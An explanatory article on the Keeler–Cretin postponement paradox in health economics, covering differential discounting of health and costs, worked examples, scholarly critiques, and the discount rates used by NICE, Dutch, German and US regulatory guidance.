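# The Keeler–Cretin paradox: discounting health and postponing lifesaving

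## What did Keeler and Cretin show, and on what assumptions?

The Keeler–Cretin paradox, also called the postponement paradox or the paralysing paradox, is a result in health economics about the timing of programmes that save lives. If an analyst discounts future health at a lower yearly rate than future money, and ranks programmes by cost per unit of health, the same programme looks better the later it starts, so no start date is ever the best. Emmett Keeler of the RAND Corporation and Shan Cretin of the University of California, Los Angeles, published the result in 1983. Health economists have since used it as a main argument for discounting health and money at the same rate.

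### Discounting money and discounting health

Discounting reduces a future amount to its present value according to how many years away it is. At a discount rate r, an amount X that arrives in t years has a present value of X/(1 + r)^t. Attema, Brouwer and Claxton (2018), in *Discounting in Economic Evaluations*, explain this with a government bond. At 2%, 100 euros grow to 102 euros in a year, so 102 euros next year are worth 100 today, and 100 euros next year are worth 98.04 today. The rates in this literature are real, meaning net of inflation.

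Economists discount money for two main reasons. First, money can earn a return, so spending it now means giving up a larger sum later. Second, people will probably be richer in future, and extra consumption adds less to the well-being of someone who already has plenty. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting future health*, gives the example of a sack of rice, which does far more for a person close to starving than for a family with enough to eat.

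A further, more contentious reason is pure time preference, which means giving well-being less weight only because it comes later. Greaves reports that moral philosophers tend to reject it and many applied analysts embrace it. The Ramsey equation, a standard formula for a society's discount rate, adds it to the effect of growing wealth: r = δ + ηg. Here δ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per head, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With δ at 1%, g at 2% and η at 1, the discount rate is 3%.

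Greaves argues that the point about growing wealth does not carry over to health, which health economists usually count in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, or the equivalent, such as two years in a condition that people rate as half as good. Researchers have traditionally built the QALY scale from people's own trade-offs between length and quality of life, so each further QALY adds roughly the same amount of well-being however many a society already has. Someone who also rejects pure time preference therefore lacks two of the usual reasons to discount health. Greaves still supports a positive rate for health, because a planned benefit may never arrive and because healthy people produce things that are worth more the sooner they exist. But she finds no reason why that rate should match the one for money.

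The choice of discount rate has large effects. Greaves calculates that at 5% a year, a death today that deprives someone of 60 healthy years counts as a loss of only 19 years.

Cost-effectiveness analysis uses two discount rates, a cost rate r_c for money and a health rate r_h for quantities of health. The rates are the same under equal discounting and different under differential discounting, usually with r_h lower. The analyst divides discounted cost by discounted health gain and prefers programmes with a lower ratio. In cost-benefit analysis, the analyst instead values every effect in money and picks the option with the largest present value of benefits minus costs. Regulators are often reluctant to put a price on lives, and cost-effectiveness analysis lets them avoid doing so.

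The analyst therefore has no price to use when comparing programmes whose benefits arrive at different times. *Discounting Human Lives* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1991) gives the example of two programmes with the same cost, one of which saves ten lives immediately and the other ten lives after fifty years. Without a discount rate for health, nobody can say whether the two have the same cost per life saved.

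### The older argument from consistency

Weinstein and Stason (1977) made an early and influential case for discounting health and costs at the same rate in *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices*. As Attema and colleagues retell the argument, if two programmes that are identical except for their dates deserve the same priority, their cost-effectiveness ratios should be equal, which happens only when r_h equals r_c.

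Suppose a life-year is worth the same amount of money, v, in every year. Then h life-years in year t are worth vh in that year and vh/(1 + r_c)^t today, where r_c is the discount rate for costs. At v per life-year, that sum buys h/(1 + r_c)^t life-years today. The analyst has in effect discounted health at the same rate as costs, even if she didn't intend to.

A related form of the argument compares values today with values at the end of the programme. Gravelle, Brouwer and colleagues (2006), in *Discounting in Economic Evaluations*, work through an example from defenders of equal rates. A technology costs £10,000 now and yields one QALY in ten years, and costs are discounted at 3.5%. The cost's value in ten years is £14,106, for one QALY. Discounting the QALY to the present at the same 3.5% gives 0.7089 QALYs, which also works out at £14,106 per QALY. Discounting it at 1.5% instead gives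 £11,605 per QALY, which appears inconsistent with the end-of-programme figure.

Gravelle and colleagues reply that the example does not specify what a QALY will be worth in ten years. If its value rises by 2% a year, and the analyst scales up the future QALY to match, both routes give £11,571, very close to the figure from the lower health rate. Consistency between dates is therefore easy to achieve, and it requires equal rates only if v stays fixed. Hammitt (2012), in *Discounting Health and Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, mostly defends the consistency argument but concedes that equal rates need the extra assumption that the dollar value of health does not change, an assumption standard presentations do not always recognise.

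### What delay does to the ratio

Keeler and Cretin (1983), in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*, treated the link between a constant price and equal rates as already known. They offered what they called "a more compelling argument" for benefits such as lifesaving, which are hard to turn into money in the first place. Their argument does not start from a price. It starts from the decision-maker's freedom to choose when a programme happens. (Not everyone agrees that this gets rid of the price: *Differential discounting in the economic evaluation of healthcare programs* counts their argument among those that work only if the value of health stays constant.)

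In their abstract, Keeler and Cretin make the claim about delay only for the case where benefits are not discounted at all (r_h = 0). Programmes are then "always improved by delay", provided the ability to produce the effect "does not diminish too quickly over time". For unequal rates in general, they warn only of "peculiar results". The broader claim, that any discount rate for health below the rate for costs favours delay, appears in later accounts such as those of Attema and colleagues and Greaves. The derivation below follows these later accounts.

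Take a one-off programme with a fixed real cost c and a health gain h, both of which fall in the year it starts. If it starts in year t, its cost has a present value of c/(1 + r_c)^t, and its health gain, discounted in the same way, is h/(1 + r_h)^t. Dividing the cost by the gain gives

ratio for a start in year t = (c/h) × ((1 + r_h)/(1 + r_c))^t

The date appears only in the exponent, so each year of delay multiplies the ratio by the fraction once more. When r_h is below r_c, the fraction is less than 1 and the ratio falls toward zero without reaching it. Waiting another year always lowers it further, so no date is best. When r_h is above r_c, the ratio rises with each year of delay, so the earliest date is best.

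Suppose the programme costs 1,000,000 and gains 100 life-years, and the cost rate is 3%. The last three columns give the cost per discounted life-year at three health rates.

| Start | Present value of the cost | r_h = 0% | r_h = 1.5% | r_h = 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| In 10 years | 744,094 | 7,441 | 8,636 | 10,000 |
| In 50 years | 228,107 | 2,281 | 4,802 | 10,000 |
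| In 100 years | 52,033 | 520 | 2,306 | 10,000 |

The programme itself is the same in every row: a million buys 100 life-years.

In the 0% column, the gain counts as 100 life-years at any date while the discounted cost shrinks, so waiting is better than acting whatever weight the analyst puts on a life-year. In the 1.5% column, fifty years of delay cut the discounted cost to 228,107 but also cut the discounted gain to about 47.5 life-years. The ratio still improves, though more slowly than at 0%, but the programme delivers less discounted health. Some critics reply that the ratio is the wrong guide to timing.

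A ratio that falls with delay also means that even a poor programme meets the agency's limit if it is postponed long enough. Suppose an agency pays no more than 10,000 per life-year and a programme costs 100,000 per life-year. If costs are discounted at 3% and health is not discounted, a plan to run the programme in 78 years meets the limit. If health is discounted at 1.5%, the wait is 157 years. In the first case, when an analyst recalculates the ratio in year 78, it is back at 100,000, and the programme has to be postponed another 78 years to meet the limit. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *To Discount or Not to Discount?*, find the absurdity in this repetition, because the case for waiting is as strong at every later date as it was at the start and the programme never happens.

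### Investing the money instead

Greaves sets up the paradox with a fixed sum of money rather than a fixed programme. A health authority can spend the sum now on treating a disease, or invest it at a return equal to the cost rate, r_c, and treat more people later. The outlay then has the same present value whenever it is spent. The number of people treated grows with the fund, and if r_h is below r_c, each year of investment adds more to the health benefit than discounting takes away.

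With the numbers from the table, a million invested at 3% grows to about 1.34 million after ten years, 4.38 million after fifty and 19.2 million after a hundred. At an unchanged price of 10,000 per life-year, those sums buy 134, 438 and 1,922 life-years. At a health discount rate of zero, these life-years all count in full. At 1.5%, their present values are about 116, 208 and 434 life-years, all more than the 100 that the million would buy today. At 3%, each present value is exactly 100.

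Dividing the original million by these discounted totals gives the same ratios as in the table, so the mathematics is the same. But with a fixed fund, the amount of discounted health itself rises with every year of waiting, whether health is discounted at 1.5% or at zero. A critic who blames the ratio therefore needs a stronger argument against this version than against the one-off programme.

*Accounting for Timing when Assessing Health-Related Policies* argues that health money can be moved through time in this way. A government could invest the cost of a project elsewhere in the economy, or use it to reduce public borrowing, and have more to spend on health care later. On this view, trading health care resources over time means trading health, so health must be discounted if its costs are. But the fund version needs a large supply of patients, because by year 100 the authority has to find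 more than nineteen times as many life-years to save, still at 10,000 each, among people who would otherwise go untreated.

Equal rates remove the advantage of waiting in both versions, but, as Greaves notes, they leave a decision-maker indifferent between any two dates. A programme that starts today and one that starts in a thousand years both score 10,000 per life-year. Anyone who thinks people who are ill now should be treated now needs a reason from outside this calculation.

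### The conditions

Short statements of the paradox tend to leave out most of what it depends on. In full, the conditions for endless delay are these:

- The dates exclude one another. Either the programme can happen only once, or the authority can spend the money only once. A vaccination round that a health service repeats every year out of that year's budget poses no such choice, because this year's round takes nothing away from next year's.
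- The programme is available at any date for the same real cost, and the health gain moves with the cost. Postponing the bill while the patients recover on the original schedule would look good at any positive cost rate, and there is nothing paradoxical about it.
- There is no last date, and the gap between the two rates never closes. If the opportunity expires in fifty years, the ratio favours year 50, which is a long delay but a finite one. If the rates become equal after fifty years, the ratio stops falling then and every later date ties with year 50.
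- The decision-maker goes by the ratio as it looks from today or, with a fixed fund, by the total of discounted health that the fund will buy.
- The programme does not lose its effect too quickly.

The last condition is the proviso in Keeler and Cretin's abstract, and it can be stated exactly. If each year of delay multiplies the health gain by 1/(1 + d), it multiplies the ratio by (1 + r_h)(1 + d)/(1 + r_c), so delay lowers the ratio only while (1 + r_h)(1 + d) is below 1 + r_c. With a cost rate of 3%, d must be under 3% if the health rate is zero, and under about 1.48% if the health rate is 1.5%. If d is 2% for the example programme, fifty years of delay lower its ratio from 10,000 to about 6,140 when the health rate is zero, but raise it to about 12,930 when the health rate is 1.5%. A real cost that rises by 2% a year, in place of the shrinking health gain, would have the same effect on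 the ratio.

There are reasons to expect some loss of this kind. Greaves mentions a treatment that depends on follow-up at a particular hospital in twenty years, when the hospital may be gone. She also points out that medicine improves, so people who fall ill later may get good care anyway. A programme aimed at them would then make less difference than a simple model predicts. The public seems to share that expectation. Cropper and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Maryland households in 1990 on choices between saving lives now and saving lives in 25 or 100 years. Among the respondents who chose the present both times, 47% said they did so because future lives would be saved some other way.

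In the formula, r_h and d affect the ranking of dates in the same way. An analyst who sets the health rate at zero but models a 3% yearly loss of effect will rank dates exactly as one who discounts health at 3% and assumes no loss. Greaves's two reasons for a positive health rate can be handled the same way, since she allows that an analyst who modelled the risks and side benefits explicitly would not need the rate. An analyst could count the same risk twice by including it in both r_h and d.

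Under this condition, equal rates alone do not determine whether delay is better. When r_h equals r_c, any loss of effect over time makes the earliest date best. But if the programme improves with time, because a treatment becomes cheaper or works better, d is negative and the ratio favours delay even at equal rates. Delay may then be sensible for as long as the improvement lasts, since waiting buys more health for the money.

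A lower rate for health favours postponing a lifesaving programme only if the programme's effect fades slowly enough with delay, although a common summary says that any such programme should be put off. Brief accounts invite that reading. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, for example, describes the paradox as interventions appearing more cost-effective the more spending is delayed, without mentioning how fast the effect fades. For a patient with a burst appendix, the effect of surgery fades to nothing within days, and no plausible gap between the two rates could make up for that. The surgeon could operate on someone else next year, but that would be a different benefit. The conditions fit better where the need is stable and the people are interchangeable to the planner, as when a health service can afford only one round of screening for a slow disease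 and can offer it to whichever group turns fifty that year.

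## Does the paradox prove that health and money need the same rate?

The inference from the paradox to equal rates has two premises and a conclusion:

- If an analyst discounts health at a lower rate than costs, postponing a lifesaving programme forever comes out best.
- Postponing it forever is absurd.
- Therefore health and costs need the same rate.

The premises rule out a lower discount rate for health than for costs, but they don't show that the two rates must be equal. A higher rate for health also avoids endless delay, because the ratio then favours the earliest date. The case for equal rates therefore needs a separate reason to exclude a higher health rate, and Greaves thinks the right rate for health could easily be higher than the one for money. Most of the dispute, though, has been about lower rates and whether they imply endless delay.

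### Do such programmes exist?

Early critics, among them Parsonage and Neuburger (1992) and Van Hout (1998), in *Discounting costs and effects*, replied on practical grounds that health services never meet projects of this kind, or that yearly budgets prevent the delay. As Jit and Mibei describe the budget argument in *Discounting in the evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of a vaccination programme*, a decision-maker usually chooses between programmes competing for this year's money, so patients in different years never compete for the same resources. Attema and colleagues add that nobody observed endless postponement in the United Kingdom before 2004 or in the Netherlands from then on, although both countries recommended a lower rate for health in those periods. They accept that this does not refute the theoretical argument.

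The lack of delays in practice is weak evidence, because an agency that only decides whether to fund a treatment now will not postpone anything, whatever discount rates it uses. The budget reply works for programmes that a health service repeats every year, but one-off programmes, such as the campaign that had eradicated smallpox by 1979, still require a decision about when to pay for them.

Gravelle and Smith (2001), in *Discounting for health effects in cost–benefit and cost‐effectiveness analysis*, rejected the practical defence, arguing that a sound procedure has to work for every project, including unusual ones. They looked for the mistake in the calculation instead.

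### A rising price for health

Suppose a unit of health is worth v in money today, and that this value grows by g_v a year. In year t, h units are then worth vh(1 + g_v)^t. Discounted at the cost rate, that is worth

vh × ((1 + g_v)/(1 + r_c))^t

today. An analyst can reach the same figure by holding the price at v and discounting the quantity of health at a rate r_h, provided that

1 + r_h = (1 + r_c)/(1 + g_v), or approximately r_h ≈ r_c − g_v.

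If costs are discounted at 6% and the value of health rises by 2.5% a year, the exact discount rate for health is 3.41%, and the approximation gives 3.5%. On this account, the money value of health is discounted at the same rate as any other money. The quantity of health is discounted at a lower rate because each unit becomes more valuable over time.

The formula also works in reverse. *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research* points out that an agency with a lower discount rate for health than for money is in effect valuing health more highly relative to money as time passes. An analyst who uses the lower rate but expects the relative value of health to stay constant contradicts herself, and the older consistency argument does apply to her.

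The usual reason to expect the value of health to rise is that people will pay more for it as they get richer. Paulden and Claxton (2009), in *Budget Allocation and the Revealed Social Rate of Time Preference for Health*, find it troubling that this reasoning gives extra weight to the health of future patients, who will probably be healthier anyway, only because they will have higher incomes. This is a serious objection to using willingness to pay as a measure of social value. An analyst who accepts it can set g_v lower, even at zero, where the formula gives equal rates. But the equal rates would then follow from the argument about what future health is worth, not from the paradox.

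### Choosing a date

Gravelle and Smith's example is a programme that costs 100 and gains 70 units of health whenever it starts. A unit is worth 2 today, so the benefit is 140 and starting now has a net value of 40. Costs are discounted at 6%, and the value of a unit of health grows by 2.5% a year. The table gives the net present value for several start dates, along with the cost-effectiveness ratio when health is discounted at 3.41% and at 6%.

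| Start | Net present value | Ratio, r_h = 3.41% | Ratio, r_h = 6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 40.00 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Year 8 | 44.28 | 1.17 | 1.43 |
| Year 9 | 44.30 | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| Year 10 | 44.23 | 1.12 | 1.43 |
| Year 25 | 37.18 | 0.77 | 1.43 |
| Year 50 | 20.69 | 0.42 | 1.43 |

The best start is year 9. (The working-paper version of the article, from 2000, gives year 8. Continuous compounding puts the peak at about 8.1 years, which may be the explanation.)

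There is a peak because the loss from waiting another year grows while the saving stays the same. Each year of waiting saves 6 in interest on the cost. It also delays the benefit, which loses 6% to discounting and regains 2.5% because health has become more valuable, a net loss of 3.5%. At the start that loss is 4.90, less than the 6 saved, so waiting is worthwhile. By year 9 the benefit has grown to 174.84 and the loss to 6.12, so waiting is no longer worthwhile.

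In general, another year of delay is worthwhile as long as the benefit is less than r_c/(r_c − g_v) times the cost. In the example that multiple is 1.71. Since r_c − g_v is close to r_h, the multiple is roughly the cost rate divided by the health rate. The outcome depends on how fast the value of health grows:

- If g_v is zero or negative, a programme that is worth doing is best done at once. One that isn't worth doing now never will be.
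- If g_v is positive but below r_c, there is a best date, and it is finite. It may be today, if the benefit is already large enough. A programme whose benefit falls short of its cost today can become worthwhile later.
- If g_v equals or exceeds r_c, waiting always pays. The formula then gives a health rate of zero or below.

An analyst who uses the ratio at 3.41% would keep postponing the programme past year 9, because the ratio keeps falling. Starting in year 50 has a ratio less than a third of that for starting now, yet the plan is worth only about half as much. The ratio is the price per unit of discounted health, not a measure of how much discounted health the plan produces. It can help an agency fill a fixed budget with different programmes, where money left over from one goes to the next. To choose between two versions of the same programme, the analyst needs the total value of each.

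Using equal rates does not identify year 9 as the best starting date either. With both rates at 6%, the cost-effectiveness ratio is 1.43 for every starting date. If the analyst uses net present value instead but keeps the price of health fixed at 2, each year of delay reduces the net present value of 40 by a year's discounting. She therefore starts now and gives up 4.30 compared with starting in year 9.

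An analyst can discount health at a lower rate than money and still find the right start date, so the lower health rate is not the source of the problem here. To do the whole calculation in units of health, the analyst discounts the 70 units at 3.41%, discounts the cost at 6%, and converts the cost into health at today's price of 2. The net gain is 20 units for a start now, rises to 22.15 for a start in year 9, and then declines.

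### When both rates are positive

Fleurbaey and Zuber reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They ask how much an extra year of life and an extra unit of consumption each add to social welfare at different dates. These two contributions need not decline at the same speed, so each has its own discount rate. They use 3% for costs and 1% for life-years, and assume that the programme costs the same and gains the same number of life-years whenever it happens.

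Fleurbaey and Zuber object that the paradox compares costs and life-years without first putting them in the same unit. If an analyst discounts money at 3% a year and health at 1%, the money value of the life-years rises by about 2% a year. The net benefit at first grows faster than that, because the cost stays fixed. As the cost becomes small relative to the benefit, growth in the net benefit slows towards 2% a year, while discounting still takes off 3%, so further delay eventually reduces the programme's present value. The same holds for any pair of positive rates, because the money value of health then grows more slowly than the rate at which the analyst discounts it. A lower health rate therefore doesn't imply endless delay as long as it is above zero, at least for a one-off programme judged by its net benefit. Fleurbaey and Zuber accept that a zero rate is different.

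A finite delay can still be long. With rates of 3% and 1%, waiting raises a programme's net value until the benefit is nearly three times the cost. A programme that just breaks even today should ideally start in about 56 years. Postponing it gives up nothing, though, because its net value today is zero. A programme already worth three times its cost should start immediately. The 56-year figure also assumes that, throughout the wait, the price doesn't change, medicine doesn't improve and nobody else treats the patients. Fleurbaey and Zuber's argument does not remove the objection that a 56-year wait is almost as absurd as an endless one.

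A rising value of health also means that a postponed programme need not be postponed again when its date arrives. In the earlier example, a programme that cost ten times the agency's limit had to wait 157 years, with costs discounted at 3% and health at 1.5%. Those rates imply that the value of a life-year rises by about 1.48% a year. If the agency's limit rises at the same rate, it will be ten times higher after 157 years, and the programme will still pass when it is reassessed then.

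### Saving the money for later

None of this yet answers the fixed-fund version of the paradox. Suppose the health authority invests Gravelle and Smith's 100 at 6% and spends the proceeds on health at today's price per unit. The net present value is 40 if it buys now, about 75 if it waits until year 9 and about 381 if it waits until year 50, and it keeps rising with further delay. Waiting longer always looks better here even in cost-benefit analysis, so the paradox can't be blamed on the ratio.

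Greaves questions whether the situation in the paradox could arise. It requires a disease that is worth treating today and whose future cases will go untreated unless the authority saves for them now. But a positive discount rate for money means that the future will be richer, and a richer health system should be willing to pay more per QALY. It will therefore fund a treatment that is good value today even without the savings. The money saved would instead pay for less cost-effective care that the future system would otherwise have left out.

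This greatly changes the earlier example, in which a million invested at 3% for fifty years bought 438 life-years at an unchanged price of 10,000 each. Suppose instead that the cost of the cheapest life-year still unfunded rises with the value of health, at 1.48% a year. By year 50 it is about 20,800, and the fund buys about 211 life-years. Discounted at 1.5%, these come to 100 life-years, the same number the million would buy today, so waiting no longer has an advantage, even though the health rate is only half the cost rate.

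The reply depends on Greaves's explicit assumption that health budgets are "set and then prioritised correctly" at each date. It also assumes that the discount rate for money is positive because of economic growth. If the rate came from pure time preference alone, it would not imply that people will be richer in the future, but Greaves rejects pure time preference on other grounds.

Gravelle and colleagues distinguish the value of a QALY from the threshold, which is what the health service pays for a QALY at the margin of its budget. The two are equal only if the budget is optimal. In one of their cases, costs are discounted at 5% and the value of a QALY rises by 3% a year, but the threshold stays constant because future budgets are too small. Money invested for twenty years then grows to 2.65 times its original amount and still buys QALYs at the old price, while each QALY is worth 1.81 times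 as much as before. After discounting, waiting is worth 1.81 times as much as spending now. Greaves's reply fails here because the future system leaves good treatments unfunded, so saved money can pay for them.

The threshold could plausibly lag behind the value of health. According to Paulden and Claxton, thresholds tend to rise as budgets and health care costs grow, and to fall as health services become more productive, for instance when cheap generic drugs arrive. If governments spend the extra money on national initiatives that ordinary funding decisions cannot displace, the threshold may not rise at all. A falling threshold strengthens the case for waiting even more because the same money then buys more health, which would be true even if health and money were discounted at the same rate.

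Even so, badly set budgets seem to justify saving only for a while. In Paulden and Claxton's model, each addition to a year's budget buys less health than the one before, so a fund that had grown for centuries would use up the cheap treatments and raise the price of the next life-year. Fleurbaey and Zuber similarly point out that saved money can buy only the medicine available when it is spent, and that the healthier people already are, the more it may cost to improve their health further. Delaying forever would make sense only if the value of health kept rising faster than its cost and every future government left increasingly cost-effective treatments unfunded.

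### What is left for equal rates

Equal rates may still be right for other reasons, but the paradox gives no evidence for or against them. Paulden and Claxton describe an agency that must produce as much discounted health as it can from a fixed budget. For that agency, the gap between the two rates should match growth in the threshold, whatever happens to the value of health. If the threshold is constant, the rates should be equal. *Discounting and decision making in the economic evaluation of health-care technologies* (2011) concludes that the choice depends on the agency's objective, whether its budget is fixed, and how fast the threshold and the value of health are likely to grow. Van Hout derives equal rates by assuming a kind of perfect market, but calls this "an extremely heroic assumption".

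Health and money need not have the same discount rate just because health services can move resources, and so health, through time. Gravelle and colleagues accept that health services can do this, but reply that the relative value of two goods can change even when both are tradable over time. Greaves gives the example of rice and beans. If rice is scarce now and plentiful later, while beans become plentiful only slowly, an extra sack of rice loses value faster than an extra sack of beans, so each good has its own discount rate. "Money" stands for an average over many such goods, and it would be odd if health had to match that average in principle.

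Equal rates can also lead to the wrong choice when the value of health is rising. Gravelle and colleagues compare two projects that each cost £100,000 now. Project A yields 10 QALYs after twenty years, and project B yields 7 after ten. With everything discounted at 5%, A costs £26,533 per QALY and B £23,270, so B looks better. If the analyst allows for a 3% yearly rise in the value of a QALY, the figures are £14,691 and £17,315, and A is better. An agency that used equal rates to avoid the paradox would therefore choose the worse project, and it would gain nothing in return because neither project can be postponed in this example.

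Defenders of equal rates are still right that the cost-effectiveness ratio is a poor guide to timing when health has the lower rate. Anyone proposing a programme could make it look more cost-effective by proposing a later start. In Gravelle and Smith's example, moving the start from year 9 to year 50 cuts the ratio from 1.14 to 0.42 but also cuts the programme's net value by more than half. Equal rates remove this incentive to delay. An agency that prefers a lower health rate can keep the ratio for programmes that start in the same year and compare start dates by net present value. But it then has to say what a unit of health is worth and how fast that value is rising, and many agencies use cost-effectiveness analysis because they want to avoid putting a price on health.

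## What part has the argument played in the rates that health agencies use?

Suppose a health service spends 10,000 today on a vaccine that gives one person an extra QALY thirty years from now. An agency that discounts health at 3% counts that QALY as 0.41 of one today, so the vaccine costs about 24,300 per discounted QALY. At a health rate of 1.5%, the QALY counts as 0.64 and the cost falls to about 15,600. An agency that pays up to 20,000 per QALY would therefore buy the vaccine only at the lower rate. Prevention often costs money at the start and improves health decades later, so a lower health rate can make vaccination much more cost-effective in the agency's analysis.

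The Keeler–Cretin paradox has influenced official rules most clearly in the United States. Agencies elsewhere have tended to give more ordinary reasons for discounting costs and health effects at the same rate, or have given no reason.

### What the agencies require

England has changed its rule several times. In 1996 the official advice was to discount costs at 6% and health at 1.5%. In 2004 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments to fund, moved to 3.5% for both. *Discounting and the Evaluation of Health Care Programs*, by Paulden, Galvanni and colleagues, recounts the dispute that followed. A Dutch team led by Werner Brouwer criticised the change, Karl Claxton and others who wrote the NICE guidance defended it, and the Dutch team then wrote a fuller critique with Hugh Gravelle. In 2011 the two sides published a joint paper.

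Meanwhile NICE had again allowed a lower discount rate for health for a few treatments. Those that met certain criteria got 3.5% for costs and 1.5% for health, and all others stayed at 3.5% for both. NICE's board addressed the exception in *Discounting of health benefits in special circumstances*, a note that accompanies the appraisal of mifamurtide, a drug for bone cancer. ISPOR, the professional society for health economics, publicised an article that called this selective use of two rates ambiguous and inconsistent, in *Nice's Scientific Credibility Compromised By Recent Amendment To Appraisal Methods* (2013). The exception later became 1.5% for both costs and health, the version quoted in *Advanced therapy medicinal products and health technology assessment principles and practices* (Jönsson, Hampson and colleagues, 2018).

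The 2026 edition of NICE's manual still requires a rate of 3.5% for both costs and health effects. A committee may consider 1.5% for both if the patients would otherwise die or live with very severe impairment, the treatment is likely to restore them to full or nearly full health, and the benefit is likely to last a very long time. NICE has also considered a general cut. O'Mahony, Paulden and McCabe (2021), in *NICE's Discounting Review*, discuss a proposal to lower both rates to 1.5% and describe industrial interests as an obstacle to rational revision. NICE decided in its methods review to keep 3.5%, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*.

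Some companies have still tried to use two rates. *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate*, a study of NICE appraisals from 2007 onward, lists the use of different rates for costs and health among the main reasons committees refused the 1.5% rate. The cases they accepted mostly involved children or extremely rare diseases.

The Netherlands has kept a lower rate for health than for costs. *Cost-effectiveness of switching to S-1* (Van Eekelen, Punt and colleagues, 2026), a study of a drug for bowel cancer, used 3% for costs and 1.5% for health, citing the Dutch government's 2024 manual for both. Germany's assessment institute, IQWiG, has recommended 3% since 2009, and German analysts apply it to both costs and health.

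The table applies these rules to two programmes, the vaccine and a drug that costs 1,000 at the end of every year for thirty years. Each programme yields one QALY in year 30.

| Rule | Costs | Health | Vaccine: cost per discounted QALY | Drug: cost per discounted QALY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| England, 1996 | 6% | 1.5% | 15,600 | 21,500 |
| England, 2026 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 28,100 | 51,600 |
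| England, 2026 (exception) | 1.5% | 1.5% | 15,600 | 37,500 |
| Netherlands | 3% | 1.5% | 15,600 | 30,600 |
| Germany | 3% | 3% | 24,300 | 47,600 |

Only the health rate matters for the vaccine, because its whole cost falls today. NICE's exception therefore treats the vaccine as well as the Dutch rule does. An agency that wants to be fairer to prevention can lower both rates to the same level instead of setting a lower rate for health than for costs, and postponing then doesn't improve the ratio. The choice matters more for the drug, because most of its cost comes later and a low cost rate makes those later payments count for more.

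In global health, analysts commonly discount both costs and health at 3%. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much healthy life each disease takes away, also used to discount lost years at 3%, but *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* notes that it no longer discounts them. This creates no paradox, because the study measures disease burden without comparing it to costs. But an analyst who uses the undiscounted health losses in a cost-effectiveness analysis, and discounts the costs at 3%, recreates the case that Keeler and Cretin warned about.

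### Which rules rest on the paradox?

*A systematic review of discounting in national health economic evaluation guidelines*, which covers publications up to July 2022, found that about 81% of 52 national guidelines recommend equal rates and about 10% recommend differential ones. The reasons for equal rates include government advice, consistency with other countries and economic development, none of which concerns the argument about delay. But a country that copies its neighbours' rates may be copying a rule that somebody once defended with the paradox, so the paradox could have more indirect influence than the stated reasons suggest.

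The paradox is much more prominent in the academic literature. Jönsson and colleagues name it as one of the two main arguments for equal rates, alongside the consistency argument, and observe that the discount rate is often set with little explicit justification. NICE's current rules, for example, state a 3.5% rate without explaining why it applies to both costs and health. Sweden uses equal rates in its main analysis, but analysts should also show the result with costs at 3% and health at 0%, the same combination as in Keeler and Cretin's abstract. This does no harm as a side calculation, because it shows how far the result depends on the health rate and nobody uses it to decide when to start a programme.

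The American rule has a much more direct link to the argument. Circular A-4 is the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. John Graham ran OMB's regulatory office when it issued the 2003 version. In *Valuing the Future*, Graham (2007) explains that agencies must apply the same rate to benefits and costs "to avoid well-documented perversities". His footnote cites Keeler and Cretin and quotes their phrase "peculiar, even absurd, consequences".

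The rule covers two kinds of analysis. Much of the work under the circular is cost-benefit analysis, in which the agency has already converted health into money. A single rate for all money is correct there regardless of the paradox, as long as the money value of health is allowed to rise over time. But the 2003 circular also tells agencies to present cost-effectiveness results, where health stays in its own units. Applying the equal-rate rule to those results assumes that the value of health stays constant, and the paradox does not support that assumption.

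In April 2023, OMB proposed revising the twenty-year-old circular (Hay and Xie 2023, *Circular A-4*). Under the 2003 version, agencies were to do one calculation at 3%, based on what savers earn after tax, and another at 7%, based on the average return on private investment. The final revision replaced both rates with a default of 2%, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The rate fell gradually to 1.1% for the distant future. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB also said agencies need not carry out cost-effectiveness analysis and encouraged them to use cost-benefit analysis instead. That reduced the number of analyses in which a separate discount rate for health could become an issue.

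In 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the revision and reinstated the 2003 text, restoring the rule that Graham traced to Keeler and Cretin. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes this change and the order's effects on environmental policy. For the vaccine, though, the level of the rate matters more than whether costs and health are discounted at the same rate. The vaccine costs about 18,100 per discounted QALY at 2%, 24,300 at 3% and 76,100 at 7%.

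### Is the value of health growing?

Whether health should be discounted at a lower rate than costs depends largely on g_v, the growth in the value of health, because g_v is the gap between the two rates when the aim is welfare and the budget is not fixed. Economists have often assumed that g_v is positive without measuring it. *Differential discounting in the economic evaluation of healthcare programs* (2019), by Jürgen John, Florian Koerber and Mareike Schad, gives an estimate for Germany.

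They borrow their method from environmental economics, where researchers faced the same problem with ecosystems. When the supply of manufactured goods grows faster than the supply of clean rivers, clean rivers become relatively scarce and their value rises. John and colleagues put health in the place of the rivers. In their model

g_v = e × (g_c − g_h)

where g_c is the growth of consumption, g_h is the growth of health, and e is the income elasticity of willingness to pay for health. An elasticity of 0.5 means that people whose income rises by 10% will pay about 5% more for the same health gain. In the model, e is also a measure of how poorly other goods make up for lost health. The worse they do as substitutes, the faster the value of health rises as consumption pulls ahead.

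They take consumption growth to be 1.55% a year, midway between a historical figure and a long-term forecast. They measure growth in health by life expectancy, which rises by about a month with each year's births, or roughly 0.1%. The literature on willingness to pay suggests an elasticity between 0.2 and 1, and multiplying this by the 1.45-point difference between the two growth rates gives a g_v of 0.3% to 1.5% a year.

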